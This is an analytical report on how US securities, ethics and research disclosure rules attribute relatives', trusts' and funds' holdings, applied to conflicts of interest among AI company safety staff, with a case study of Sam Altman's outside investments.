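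Rule 16a-1 has an even longer family list, but a relative's stock normally counts only if the relative lives with the insider. Sharing a home creates a presumption that they also share money, which the insider can rebut by showing, for example, that a father who lives with them keeps his finances separate. An unmarried partner is not on the list, but the partner's stock can still count if the insider shares in the profit. A longer list therefore doesn't always mean that a rule covers more. A safety lead's sister who lives in another city counts under Item 404 but usually not under Rule 16a-1, though both list siblings.

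The auditor rule sets different limits for different relatives. Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, a copy of the rule with its 2020 amendments, defines immediate family as a spouse, spousal equivalent and dependants. For people on the audit team and their managers, even one share in the client held by any of these relatives compromises the auditor's independence. Close family also includes parents, siblings and children who are not dependants. Shares held by these additional relatives compromise the auditor's independence only if the relatives control the client or have filed a public report of owning more than 5% of it. This seems sensible, as an auditor may not know about a sister's small investments but would probably know if she owned a tenth of a company.

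The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) requires researchers with Public Health Service grants to consider their own financial interests and, among relatives, only those of a spouse and dependent children. These rules were still in force in June 2026, and eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* then required each institution to keep an up-to-date written policy.

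The SEC defines family far more widely when the purpose is to exempt people from regulation. Its rule on family offices, in the copy on CustomsMobile, includes the descendants of a common ancestor up to ten generations back, and their spouses. That definition lets a rich family manage its money through one private firm without registering the firm as an investment adviser. It would not work for a declaration, because few people could name all those relatives or list their shares.

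### Companies, partnerships and funds

Someone who owns 3% of a company that owns 3% of a chip maker has a very small interest in the chip maker. A rule has to set the point at which shares held by an entity count as the investor's own.

Under Rule 13d-3, anyone who can decide how a company or fund votes or sells the shares it holds is a beneficial owner of those shares, however little of the company or fund they own. They must add these shares to any others of the same class that they beneficially own. An investor who has no say in these decisions is not a beneficial owner of the shares.

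Under Rule 16a-1, whether shares count as one's own depends first on who gains from them, but also on who controls them. A general partner, who runs a partnership, must report a proportion of its shares equal to their share of its profits or of its capital, whichever is larger. If a fund holds one million shares in a company, and its general partner put up 2% of the capital but receives 20% of the profits, the rule attributes 200,000 shares to the general partner. A shareholder in an investment company does not have to report any of the company's portfolio unless they are a controlling shareholder or have a say in how it invests. Somebody could therefore own 30% of such a company, receive 30% of its gains and report nothing, if others control the company and its investments. The rule also excludes mutual funds registered with the SEC and broad market indexes.

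Under Item 404, related persons who together own less than 10% of the other company in a deal have no indirect material interest in the deal through that ownership. A director who owns 6% of a data-centre firm cannot rely on this exclusion if her sister owns another 5%, because their combined stake is 11%. A similar exclusion applies to limited partners, who put money into a partnership but do not run it, if the related persons' combined interest is below 10%. These limits are generous for very large companies. A 1% stake in a cloud company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 billion and would fall well within the exclusion.

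Item 404 also excludes a benefit that a person receives solely as a shareholder in the reporting company, if all holders of the same class benefit in proportion to their shares. An executive whose shares rise in value after a model release has therefore had no related-person transaction with the employer, and Item 404 is not a way to find out about employer equity.

The auditor rule covers more indirect holdings than the other securities rules do. An investment through an intermediary counts as a direct investment if the auditor, or a member of the auditor's immediate family, controls the intermediary or takes part in its investment decisions. It also counts if the intermediary has at least 20% of its money in the client, unless the intermediary is a diversified fund that the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) exempts, such as an ordinary mutual fund. If a private fund worth $1 million holds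 $200,000 of the client's shares, an auditor who has put $1,000 into the fund is not independent. Below 20%, the auditor must still consider whether the indirect interest is material.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trusts, estates, and investment funds* requires federal officials to report the holdings of any fund or "other financial arrangement" that gives them, a spouse or a dependent child income or a beneficial interest. The main exception is for widely held funds that are publicly available or widely diversified, if the official has no control over the investments. A private fund with six investors doesn't qualify, so the official must find out what it owns.

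Section 208 also counts the holdings of organisations that the official serves. Under an ethics rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), these interests disqualify an employee "to the same extent as if they were the employee's own". By the same reasoning, a safety lead who was an unpaid director of a small charity would have to consider the charity's shares in chip companies, even though the lead could never receive money from them. The officials' form does not match this rule either, because officials must list the outside position on it but not everything the organisation owns.

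The Public Health Service rule is more lenient with funds. Researchers need not disclose income from mutual funds, retirement accounts and other investment vehicles whose investments they do not directly control. But any direct equity in a private company is a significant interest if it reasonably appears related to the researcher's work. For a listed company, the threshold is $5,000, which covers both the shares and any pay from the company in the past year.

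The Public Health Service rule does not require researchers at a for-profit institution to disclose their shares in that institution. This exclusion may be reasonable in a rule about outside interests that could bias publicly funded research, but copying it would be a serious weakness at an AI company, because it would exempt the largest financial interest that most of the safety staff have.

Section 208 gives officials a somewhat higher allowance for small holdings. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the exemption for certain securities from $5,000 to $15,000 and created another for mutual funds that specialise in one industry. Suppose a spouse owns $10,000 of shares in a listed chip maker. A researcher would have to disclose the shares if they were relevant to the work. An official would have to list them on Form 278e, where the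 threshold for most investments is $1,000, but section 208 would still let the official decide a matter that affected the chip maker. An auditor whose client was the chip maker would lose independence because of the shares.

A holding that counts as the declarant's own does not always require recusal, even if it is too large for the small-holding exemption. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary of the statute, explains that an official has a disqualifying interest only if there is a close causal link between the matter and the interest. Suppose the spouse of someone at an AI company owns shares in the company's cloud supplier. Delaying one model by a week might not move the supplier's share price at all, so the shares might give the declarant no reason to withdraw from that decision, even though they count as the declarant's own.

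Another SEC definition covers both financial gain and control. For certain shareholder documents, a person's "associates" include any organisation in which the person is an officer, a partner or the owner of at least 10% of a class of shares, according to eCFR. They also include relatives who share the person's home, and any trust in which the person has a substantial beneficial interest or serves as trustee. The definition is broad, but it doesn't say how large an interest must be to count as "substantial".

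### Trusts

In a trust, the settlor puts in assets, a trustee owns and manages them, and one or more beneficiaries receive the income or eventually the assets themselves. The same person can have more than one of these roles. A settlor can cancel a revocable trust and take the assets back, but normally cannot do so with an irrevocable one.

Rule 13d-3 treats a power to revoke a trust much like an option. If the settlor can recover the shares within sixty days by revoking the trust, the settlor is their beneficial owner, even if a bank currently makes all the decisions. Insider reporting is less strict, because under Rule 16a-8, which applies Rule 16a-1 to trusts, a settlor who can revoke the trust without anyone else's consent must report its shares only if the settlor also has or shares control over the investments. On Form 278e, officials would normally report the holdings of trusts they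 set up for their own benefit, whether or not they could revoke them.

An official must report the holdings of an irrevocable trust if the official, the spouse or a dependent child receives income from it or has a vested interest, which is a present right to property. The form does not cover nonvested interests. If an aunt leaves shares in trust for a child who will receive them only at 30, and they otherwise go to a cousin, the child may have no vested interest to report. According to eCFR, a separate federal rule on investments that agencies forbid their staff to hold also excludes future interests created by someone outside the immediate household, but includes stock options.

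Insider reporting also depends on who controls the investments. A beneficiary has no interest to report if the trustee has exclusive control over them, even though the beneficiary will receive all the profit. A trustee who doesn't personally benefit may still have to report, because Rule 16a-8 (as published on FindLaw) attributes a family member's interest to the trustee if at least one beneficiary is in the trustee's immediate family. A mother who manages a trust for her son must include his interest in its shares. She doesn't have to if a bank manages the trust, although her son stands to gain just as much.

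An auditor cannot normally serve as voting trustee of a trust that contains a client's shares, unless the auditor has no authority over its investments. Section 208 includes trustees in its list of organisations and roles, so an official who is trustee for a niece must consider the trust's holdings even though a niece is not on the list of relatives. Item 404 and the Public Health Service rule have no separate provisions on trusts, so a company applying Item 404 must decide whether a trust gives the related person a material indirect interest in a deal. Under the Public Health Service rule, a university must decide whether a trust is one of the investment vehicles that its researchers may leave out of their disclosures.

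A blind trust is meant to keep its beneficiary from controlling its investments or knowing what they are, though the beneficiary still gains when they rise in value. It offers little protection at first, because people who have just transferred their shares know what the trust contains. US ethics law accounts for this. Officials with a qualified blind trust, one that the Office of Government Ethics has approved, need not report its current holdings on Form 278e, but Section 208 continues to apply to the original assets until the trustee notifies the official that they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000. An AI company founder who put only employer shares into a blind trust would gain little independence until the trustee sold most of them.

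The securities rules have no equivalent approval system. Under Rule 13d-3, a settlor who gives an independent trustee all power to vote and sell the trust's securities, and cannot revoke the trust within sixty days, is generally no longer their beneficial owner. But the rule still treats the settlor as the owner if they used a trust, power of attorney or other device to shed ownership as part of a scheme to evade the reporting requirements. The auditor rule lists several exceptions, including one for unsolicited gifts and inheritances sold within 30 days, but none for blind trusts. An auditor whose blind trust holds 20% or more of its value in the client would still lose independence.

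### One household under eight tests

An invented household shows how far the rules disagree. A safety lead at a listed AI developer lives with a spouse and their ten-year-old child. Five holdings could matter:

- The spouse is an engineer at a listed cloud supplier and has options on 10,000 of its shares, with a purchase price of $60. The shares trade at $100, so the options would be worth 10,000 × ($100 − $60) = $400,000 if the spouse could exercise them all today. The spouse owns far less than 10% of the supplier.
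- The lead's brother, who lives in another city, owns 12% of a listed rival.
- The child's grandmother created an irrevocable trust worth $200,000, of which $50,000 is in a chip maker. A bank is the trustee and has sole control over the investments. It pays the income to the child and sends the parents a yearly statement.
- The lead has put $100,000 into a friend's private investment fund as a limited partner, which gives the lead 4% of the fund. The fund has 30% of its money in a private data-centre builder, so the lead's share of that investment is $30,000.
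- The lead gave 5,000 employer shares to a donor-advised fund and still recommends grants from it. The charity that runs the fund has not sold the shares.

The table shows whether the holding counts as the lead's own or, under Item 404, could require disclosure. For each rule, the lead is assumed to be in the position that the rule covers, for example an official under section 208, a member of the audit team under Rule 2-01 or an insider of the company whose shares are in question. For Item 404, each outside company is also assumed to have a contract with the employer worth more than $120,000.

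| Test | Spouse's options | Brother's stake | Child's trust | Friend's fund | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual declaration | No | No | No | Name of the fund only | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 208 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Form 278e | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Item 404 | Probably not | Probably | No | No | No |
| Rule 16a-1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Rule 13d-3 | No | No | No | No | Only with power over votes or sales |
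| Rule 2-01 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 42 CFR Part 50 | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably not | No |

The rules agree most about the spouse's options. Five rules count them because of the marriage, and Rule 16a-1 also relies on the shared home. Rule 13d-3 does not count them, because the lead has no power over them. Item 404 probably would not require disclosure based on the options, since the spouse owns so little of the supplier. But the spouse's job is a separate connection, and Item 404 could require disclosure if the spouse managed the supplier's contract with the lead's employer and earned a commission on it. The auditor rule has an exception for shares that a relative unavoidably receives as pay, but it covers only people less closely connected to an audit, such as a partner in the same office, and not the audit team.

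In California, where many AI companies are based, spouses generally each own half of what either earns during the marriage, so stock options in one spouse's name may partly belong to the other. A form that covered everything the declarant owns, rather than only what is in the declarant's name, could therefore include part of a spouse's options without any attribution rule.

The brother's stake counts under the auditor rule because he is a close family member and must have filed a public report of owning more than 5%. Item 404 also covers siblings, and his 12% is too large for the under-10% exclusion, though the company would still have to judge whether his interest in the contract was material. The other rules either omit siblings or require a shared home, power over the shares or a share in the profit. His investment could also influence the lead in an unusual direction, toward recommending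 a delay, because a delay may benefit a rival.

For an official, the child's trust counts because the child is a dependent minor who already receives the income. Its $50,000 in chip shares is well above the $15,000 exemption. The official could leave the trust's holdings off Form 278e if the bank sent no statements and the family did not know what the trust held, because nobody in the immediate household created it. The auditor rule counts the trust because shares in the chip maker make up 25% of its value. Rule 16a-1 leaves the trust out because the bank has exclusive control, but would include it if the lead replaced the bank as trustee. Item 404 excludes the child's interest because it is a tiny percentage of the chip maker. It is unclear whether the trust counts for a researcher, because the Public Health Service rule covers dependent children but exempts investment vehicles that the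 researcher does not directly control.

The friend's fund is the only holding on the individual declaration, because the partnership interest is in the lead's name. A reader would see the fund's name but nothing about data centres. An official would have to list the builder separately, and could not use the $15,000 exemption, because the builder's shares are not publicly traded. The auditor rule counts the investment because the builder makes up 30% of the fund. Rules 16a-1 and 13d-3 do not count it, because the friend makes all the decisions, and the Public Health Service rule probably exempts it for the same reason.

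None of the rules clearly counts the shares in the donor-advised fund as the lead's own. The lead has given them away and cannot profit from them, so they don't meet the gain test. The lead's right to recommend grants does not include a right to vote or sell the shares. Some charities also let donors advise on how to invest the account, and if the charity always followed the lead's advice, the lead would arguably share investment power under Rule 13d-3. The auditor rule is similarly uncertain. It covers people who take part in an intermediary's investment decisions, but it isn't clear that a donor still has an "investment" after an irrevocable gift. At $500 each, the shares are worth $2.5 million, and a 3% fall would leave $75,000 less for the causes the lead supports. A committed donor might well care about that loss, even though it would not make the lead poorer.

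The number of holdings a rule counts is a poor measure of how well it identifies what this household could lose. Rule 16a-1 counts only the spouse's options, but these make up $400,000 of the $480,000 the household has at stake in the cloud supplier, the chip maker and the data-centre builder. Item 404 would probably produce one disclosure, about the brother's stake, and the household gains nothing from that stake.

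## Ways an interest stays out of an individual declaration

The hypothetical safety lead could truthfully have listed only the name of a friend's fund on an individual declaration, even though the household had $480,000 at stake in three other companies.

An individual declaration can miss an interest if it covers only the declarant and not relatives, or if it requires the name of a company or fund but not its holdings. It may also leave out influence without ownership, contracts, and interests held on other days of the year if it covers only a single date. People use all the arrangements described below for ordinary reasons, so a missing entry is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

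### Shares that belong to relatives

A relative who buys shares with their own money owns both the shares and the gain, but how much of that gain reaches the declarant depends on the family. Couples who share a bank account share the gain, whether or not they are married. A declarant may inherit a parent's shares, perhaps decades later and in an unknown amount. An adult son's shares normally bring a declarant nothing, but if she has been paying his rent, his gain saves her money. A sister's shares may have no financial effect on the declarant, in which case the concern is loyalty.

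Most such holdings have nothing to do with the declarant's job. Spouses have their own careers, and parents often give shares to adult children to reduce estate taxes. Financial Express reports that in Anthropic's prospectus, the total for Daniela Amodei, the company's president, includes her husband's options and restricted stock units. A form that covered only holdings in her own name would have left them out.

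A relative may also hold shares on the declarant's behalf. For example, a brother might buy shares in his own name with the declarant's money and agree to pass on the profit. A careful declarant would probably count these shares as their own, but a direct question on the form would make it clear that they must be declared.

### Companies, funds and vehicles named without their contents

Someone who moves investments into a personal company still controls them and receives the gains, but the company legally owns them. People do this to limit liability, keep accounts in one place or manage several relatives' money together. If a form asks only for the names of holdings, the declarant can truthfully name the company without listing the investments it owns.

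Suppose an Anthropic safety lead owns a company that holds shares in Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and accepts up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the rent. Broadcom is therefore both a supplier and a lender to Anthropic. A compliance officer would not see this connection at once if the lead's disclosure form named only the lead's company and not Broadcom.

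Investments are harder to trace through a family office, because the office may own nothing itself and only manage assets that belong to several companies and trusts. A form that names the office can therefore be accurate without helping a reader find any of the investments.

A declarant may hold a minority interest in someone else's fund, sharing in the gains while the manager makes the decisions. This is a normal way to invest in young companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has had a similar interest in Sam Altman's family office. The declarant may receive only a total value each quarter, or may know the portfolio but have promised to keep it confidential. Confidentiality is an obstacle to declaring the holdings, but an employer can still ask for the manager's name, the industries the fund invests in, and how concentrated it is. Concentration matters because $100,000 in a fund with five companies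 is a much larger interest in each company than the same amount in a fund with three hundred.

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) pools investors' money for a single deal. According to OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance, an SPV is usually a limited liability company, and its investors appear on a start-up's list of shareholders as one line instead of 50. The organiser normally controls the SPV, and the investors receive the gains. OnlyCFO considers many simple SPVs useful because the company has fewer shareholders to deal with and people with modest sums can invest. But an SPV's name need not mention the company whose shares it was formed to buy.

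### Influence over shares that someone else owns

A mother who puts shares in a trust for her children gives up their value and any gains, but the wealth stays in the family. She may also keep control of the shares, either as trustee or through a power to replace the trustee. Parents set up these trusts to pay for education, protect money from a child's creditors or reduce tax.

The prospectus attributes 9,497,900 shares to Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, but he directly holds only 153,960 of them, according to Financial Express. He could acquire another 7,843,940 within 60 days through his own options, and a trust he controls has options on the remaining 1.5 million. The prospectus disclosed all of these interests, but a form limited to shares in his own name would have captured only 1.6% of the total. A form that also covered his own options would have captured 84% and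 still missed the trust's options.

People who give shares to a foundation may sit on its board and keep some influence over the money, as donors to a donor-advised fund do. US donors use these arrangements because they can usually deduct the gift from their taxable income and avoid tax on the gain. The charity normally gets the votes along with the shares, although it can sign them over. Rijo reports that two irrevocable voting proxies give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders in Anthropic. The proxies cover 4,621,120 shares, worth about $384 million at the offering price of $83, and the charities keep the financial benefit.

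Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, had 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, worth about $781,000 at the offering price. A donor-advised fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, more than 380 times the value of his own. As with the safety lead's donated shares, any gain would go to causes he supports, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a financial declaration should include the fund's stake.

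### Contracts, debts, prospects and recent transfers

Under a forward contract on private shares, an employee promises to deliver shares later, often after a stock market listing, at a price fixed now. Suppose an employee accepts $300 each today for 1,000 shares to be delivered after the listing. If the price then reaches $500, the buyer gains $200,000 and the employee gains nothing more. The employee still appears as the owner until delivery, so the employee's declaration lists the shares even though any gain belongs to the buyer. The buyer has the whole interest in the price but no shares to declare. Employees can use such contracts to raise cash or lock in a price when they cannot sell, although an employer may forbid these contracts.

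Employees can also raise cash by pledging shares as security for a loan, typically to buy a house or to pay the tax on their options. They remain the owners and keep the gains. A declaration would list the shares but not the debt, which can make a small fall in the price much more serious. Take the safety lead whose 20,000 shares were worth $10 million. Suppose the lead has borrowed $4.9 million and the loan must never exceed half the value of the shares. A 3% fall would reduce the shares' value to $9.7 million and the limit to

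0.5 × $9.7 million = $4.85 million.

The loan would now be $50,000 over the limit. The lender could demand cash or sell some of the shares, whereas a lead without a loan could wait for the price to recover.

An expected job or deal can stay out of a declaration because it is not yet an asset. A safety lead might be interviewing at a security firm while deciding whether its product makes a model safe enough to release, or a friend might have promised the lead a place in a start-up's next funding round. The lead does not control the outcome and may never benefit, but has a reason to please the other side. Such discussions are common, but people usually prefer not to tell their employer about them, and they are unlikely to answer honestly about job interviews on a form that their own manager reads.

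Finally, a declaration that covers only one day leaves out anything the declarant sold or gave away before then. If a lead approves a release on 5 November, sells shares in a supplier on 12 December and completes a form on 31 December, the form will omit an interest the lead held when making the decision. A genuine sale ends the lead's benefit and control, but a lead who gives the shares to a partner may keep both in practice. A sale or gift just before the form is due may have an innocent explanation. People often sell or give away shares in December for tax reasons, a lead may have sold because a colleague pointed out the conflict, and the company usually chooses the date when private shares are sold.

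Asking the following questions would reveal these interests. An employer could generally check the answers against records held by someone other than the declarant.

| Arrangement | Question for the declarant | Who else has records |
|---|---|---|
| Relative's holding | What do your spouse or partner, children, parents and siblings own, as far as you know? Does anyone hold an asset for you? | The relative and the relative's broker |
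| Company or family office | What do the companies that you control own, including through other companies? Which investments does your family office manage? | The accountant or the family office |
| Minority interest in a fund | Who manages the fund, and which of its investments do you know about? | The fund manager |
| Trust for relatives | Have you created a trust, do you manage one, or can you replace a trustee? What does the trust hold? | The trustee |
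| Foundation or donor-advised fund | Can you vote, direct or advise on assets that a charity owns? | The charity |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Have you put money into a vehicle in order to gain from a particular company's shares? | The vehicle's organiser |
| Forward contract | Have you signed a contract whose value depends on a share price? | The other party |
| Pledged shares | Which of your shares secure a loan, and when could the lender sell them? | The lender |
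| Expected job or deal | Are you discussing work, an investment or a sale with a company that your decisions could affect? | The other party |
| Recent transfer | What have you sold or given away in the past year, when, and to whom? | The broker or the company whose shares they were |

### Concealment, lawful omission and ignorance

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are safety leads at different AI companies. Each is married to someone who owns 10,000 shares in a chip maker, and each leaves those shares out of a declaration. Ana's form covers only shares in her own name. Ben's form also covers a spouse's shares, but his wife bought hers before they met and has never mentioned them. Carla's form also covers a spouse's shares, and she discussed her husband's with him a week before she signed it.

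Ana has made a lawful omission, because she answered the question her employer asked. Ben is honestly ignorant, so his answer is wrong but not a lie, and he should correct it when he finds out. Carla has concealed the shares if she understood the question and left them out on purpose. If she misread the form or forgot, she made a mistake, perhaps a careless one.

Whether someone broke the rule is again separate from whether the shares could influence them. Ben's wife's shares cannot influence him while he doesn't know about them. Ana knows about her husband's shares and could be influenced as much as Carla, even though Ana fully complied with her employer's rule. An employer that punished Carla but left the form Ana signed unchanged would deal with the dishonesty and leave the same conflict of interest in place.

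Investigators would first need the exact wording of the form when the declarant signed it, including any instructions and definitions. Without it, they cannot distinguish Ana's case from the others. To distinguish Ben's case from Carla's, they need evidence of what the declarant knew. A joint tax return that lists dividends from the chip maker would weaken a claim not to have known about the shares, as would messages about them or account statements sent to a shared email address. Separate finances and a purchase long before the marriage would support the claim. A prompt correction is some evidence of good faith, but weaker evidence if it came only after a journalist asked.

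A transfer to a relative raises further questions about who paid for the shares, who receives the income and whether the relative later gives the shares back. If Ana gave her husband the shares the day after she learned that she would have to declare them, and he gave them back a month after the form was due, she probably arranged the transfer to avoid declaring them. Leaving them off the form would still not break a rule that covers only shares in her name on one date, but it could break one that, like the evasion clause for large shareholders, disregards transfers made to avoid disclosure. An employer that wants to forbid such deliberate but lawful omissions has to mention purpose in its rule.

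Ignorance can be deliberate too. A declarant who asks a brother never to mention his investments can truthfully say they know nothing about them. This could be a sensible way to avoid influence if the declarant really has no idea what he owns. It is much less convincing if the brother has worked for ten years at a chip maker that pays its engineers in shares. A rule can deal with this by requiring a reasonable effort to find out, which might mean asking a spouse once a year but, for a sibling, only reporting what the declarant already knows.

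Outsiders usually have almost none of this evidence. If a newspaper revealed that an OpenAI researcher's husband owned shares in a supplier, readers who had not seen the company's policy could not tell whether the researcher had to declare the shares, let alone whether the researcher had declared them.

### Why interests in private AI companies are hard to trace

A declaration of listed shares is easier to check than one of private shares, although the United States has no public list of everyone who owns a listed company. Investors normally hold listed shares through a broker, whose statements show the company and the number of shares. An employer can ask for the statements, and anyone can look up the price. Someone with an interest in a private AI company may have only a contract or a letter from the organiser of a special purpose vehicle (SPV).

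A private company normally need not publish its register of shareholders, and a stock market listing reveals only part of it. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's prospectus identified Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders but did not name investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. It gives a valuation of about $1.4 trillion at the top of the planned price range, which would make a 5% stake worth about $70 billion. Earlier press reports put ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at more than $14 billion. A safety lead's sister could be a partner in an investment firm with a stake of that size, and the prospectus would not name the firm.

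Share prices are also rarely available, so a declaration can go out of date without anyone noticing. At Anthropic's value of $17.66 a share at the end of 2025, 283 shares would have been worth $4,998, and a declarant could correctly have left them off a form with a $5,000 threshold. At the offering price less than eleven months later, they were worth $23,489. Even in the financing contracts it published with its prospectus, Anthropic blacked out several of the prices at which lenders could convert their notes into shares.

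SPVs can also invest in one another. If one vehicle has 50 investors, and one of these is another vehicle with 50 investors of its own, there are 99 people behind a single line on the company's register. A person at the bottom of such a chain knows the name of their own vehicle but may know little about those above it, each of which may charge fees. OnlyCFO warns that a multi-layered arrangement often starts to resemble a scam.

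The main worry in Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) is that many people, and perhaps institutions, wrongly believe they own Anthropic shares. Their mistake does not remove the conflict of interest. If a safety lead's husband pays $200,000 for an interest in a rival, and the interest later proves worthless, the lead will still want the rival to do well for as long as the couple believe the interest is valid. A declaration should therefore include interests that may be invalid, along with the price paid for each and its current value.

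### Do transfer restrictions give the company a record?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict transfers of their private shares. OpenAI (2025) requires written consent for any direct or indirect transfer of its equity, including pledges, and transfers without consent are void. The company warns that interests in SPVs, digital tokens and forward contracts can violate this rule, and that a violation may invalidate the underlying equity. It also says that not every offer of its shares, or of exposure to them, is problematic, which leaves room for vehicles that have its consent.

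The rules Anthropic (2026) described before its listing were stricter about SPVs. The board had to approve any transfer of stock or of an interest in stock, and the company did not allow SPVs to acquire its shares. In May 2026 Anthropic named eight unauthorised firms, including the well-known trading platforms Hiive and Forge Global, according to Quartz (2026). By early October Anthropic named only one in its notice, Unicorns Exchange, and cautioned that removing a firm did not mean it had approved the firm's vehicles. A declarant who had invested through one of the other seven could not tell from the notice whether the investment was valid.

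These restrictions give a developer a good record of its direct holders, including any spouse, family trust or foundation that receives shares with its approval. The developer could check a safety lead's declaration against this record, although neither company's notice mentions such a check. However, an approved investment fund appears on the register as one holder, and the notices do not require it to name its own investors. A safety lead's father could therefore have money in Anthropic through an ordinary venture fund without breaking the rules and without Anthropic knowing.

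Records are worst for the interests that the companies try hardest to prevent. Anthropic does not record unapproved transfers, so its register still lists the seller as the owner and omits the buyer. An OpenAI employee who reported a forward contract on a conflict of interest form would be admitting to a violation for which they might lose the shares. If the people who read the form also enforce the transfer rules, the employee has a strong reason to leave the contract out.

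For interests in competitors and suppliers, the developer's own register is no help, and it depends on what its staff declare.

Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Brokers generally hold listed shares in the name of a central depository's nominee rather than the customer's. If a safety lead's spouse buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq, the company's register will probably not include the spouse's name, and Anthropic will have to rely on the lead to report the purchase.

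## OpenAI: the outside investments of Altman and Brockman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has stakes in several companies that supply OpenAI or do business with it. The value of the largest stakes became public in May 2026, when a lawyer for Elon Musk showed a list in court. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, was suing OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. His lawyers had a strong incentive to make these investments look bad, and much of the remaining detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. But Altman and Brockman confirmed several of the main holdings in their testimony.

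### Altman's statement that he had no equity

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman testified that he had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he said. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Mint. A company spokesman told Fortune (2024) that Altman also had no profit-participation units, the equity-like pay that some OpenAI employees received.

Altman has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he was running when he co-founded the company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed this at the trial. The value of the interest is unclear. His usual statement that he has no direct stake is consistent with it, but someone who heard only that he had no equity would probably have concluded that he could not profit from a rise in OpenAI's value.

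Regulatory filings in early 2024 showed that Altman owned more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had raised $175 million to invest in young AI companies. OpenAI's spokesman said that Altman would receive no financial benefit from the fund. An individual declaration would have listed the fund even if he could not gain from it. The declaration might also have named Y Combinator, but it would not have mentioned Y Combinator's interest in OpenAI, through which Altman could gain from shares he did not directly own.

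### What the directors knew in 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. His investments were part of the dispute. Some directors felt that, without a list of his start-up holdings, they could not tell how he might benefit from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. Former directors testified in 2026 to a wider "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

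According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman said there were "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was not trying to deceive the board. OpenAI's conflict of interest policy from that time is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it required him to list the start-ups. The directors may have been complaining that he broke the policy or that it required too little disclosure.

After Altman's reinstatement, a new board created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The committee can ask him to disclose holdings that no law requires him to publish. But OpenAI has described the committee's work as concerning the company's leaders, so a safety researcher's shares in a chip maker would still be left to the unpublished staff policy.

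### The nine companies in the court exhibit

On 12 May 2026 Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The values were as of 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports these figures:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
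| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025 |

The other four were Degree, which makes personnel software under the name Lattice; Humane, which made AI devices; Software Applications, an AI software company; and Trialspark, a drug company now called Formation Bio. The four stakes with values in the table total about $2.6 billion, almost two-thirds of it in Helion.

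The size of Altman's stake in a company does not reliably indicate the size of OpenAI's deal with it. OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, in which Altman had only $3.2 million. The date that a declaration covers also matters. Altman's Reddit holding was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024, and OpenAI signed a content deal with the company in May of that year, but a declaration that covered only 31 December 2025 would have omitted that holding.

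Most of the total was in private companies, whose values were estimates. Helion has no revenue, and its valuation came from a funding round in January 2025. The exhibit covered only companies that had already done business with OpenAI, while Altman has invested in hundreds of start-ups. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile summary of American press reports, says *The Wall Street Journal* identified more than 80 companies in his portfolio and found at least ten that had a deal with OpenAI or were negotiating one.

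Altman has also pledged start-up shares as security for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies. It is unclear whether the pledged shares include Helion shares. If they do, a higher valuation for Helion would also let him borrow more.

### Hydrazine and Stoke Space

Altman holds some of his investments through Hydrazine, which began as his venture capital firm and is now the family office he shares with his husband. The press has described only one Hydrazine holding in connection with OpenAI, a stake in the Washington state rocket maker Stoke Space. A person familiar with the matter told *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman's husband had made the investment through Hydrazine.

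In the summer of 2025 Altman asked Stoke whether it wanted to work with OpenAI on data centres in space. He proposed that OpenAI buy the company or become its controlling shareholder. By December, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active, but the two companies continued to discuss a rocket-launch agreement in 2026. The family's stake was not public until April 2026.

If Altman's declaration had listed only assets in his own name, it might have listed Hydrazine or nothing at all, depending on who legally owns the family office. Either way, a director who read it would not have learned about the stake in Stoke. To reveal the stake, the form would have had to cover both his husband's interests and the family office's holdings. It is unclear whether Altman told the board about the stake before he proposed the deal, so the fact that it wasn't public doesn't mean he concealed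 it from OpenAI.

Stoke was not among the nine companies in the exhibit because the talks with it had produced no purchase. But a declaration is most useful when an idea is first proposed, while colleagues can still ask whether they would consider it if someone else had suggested it.

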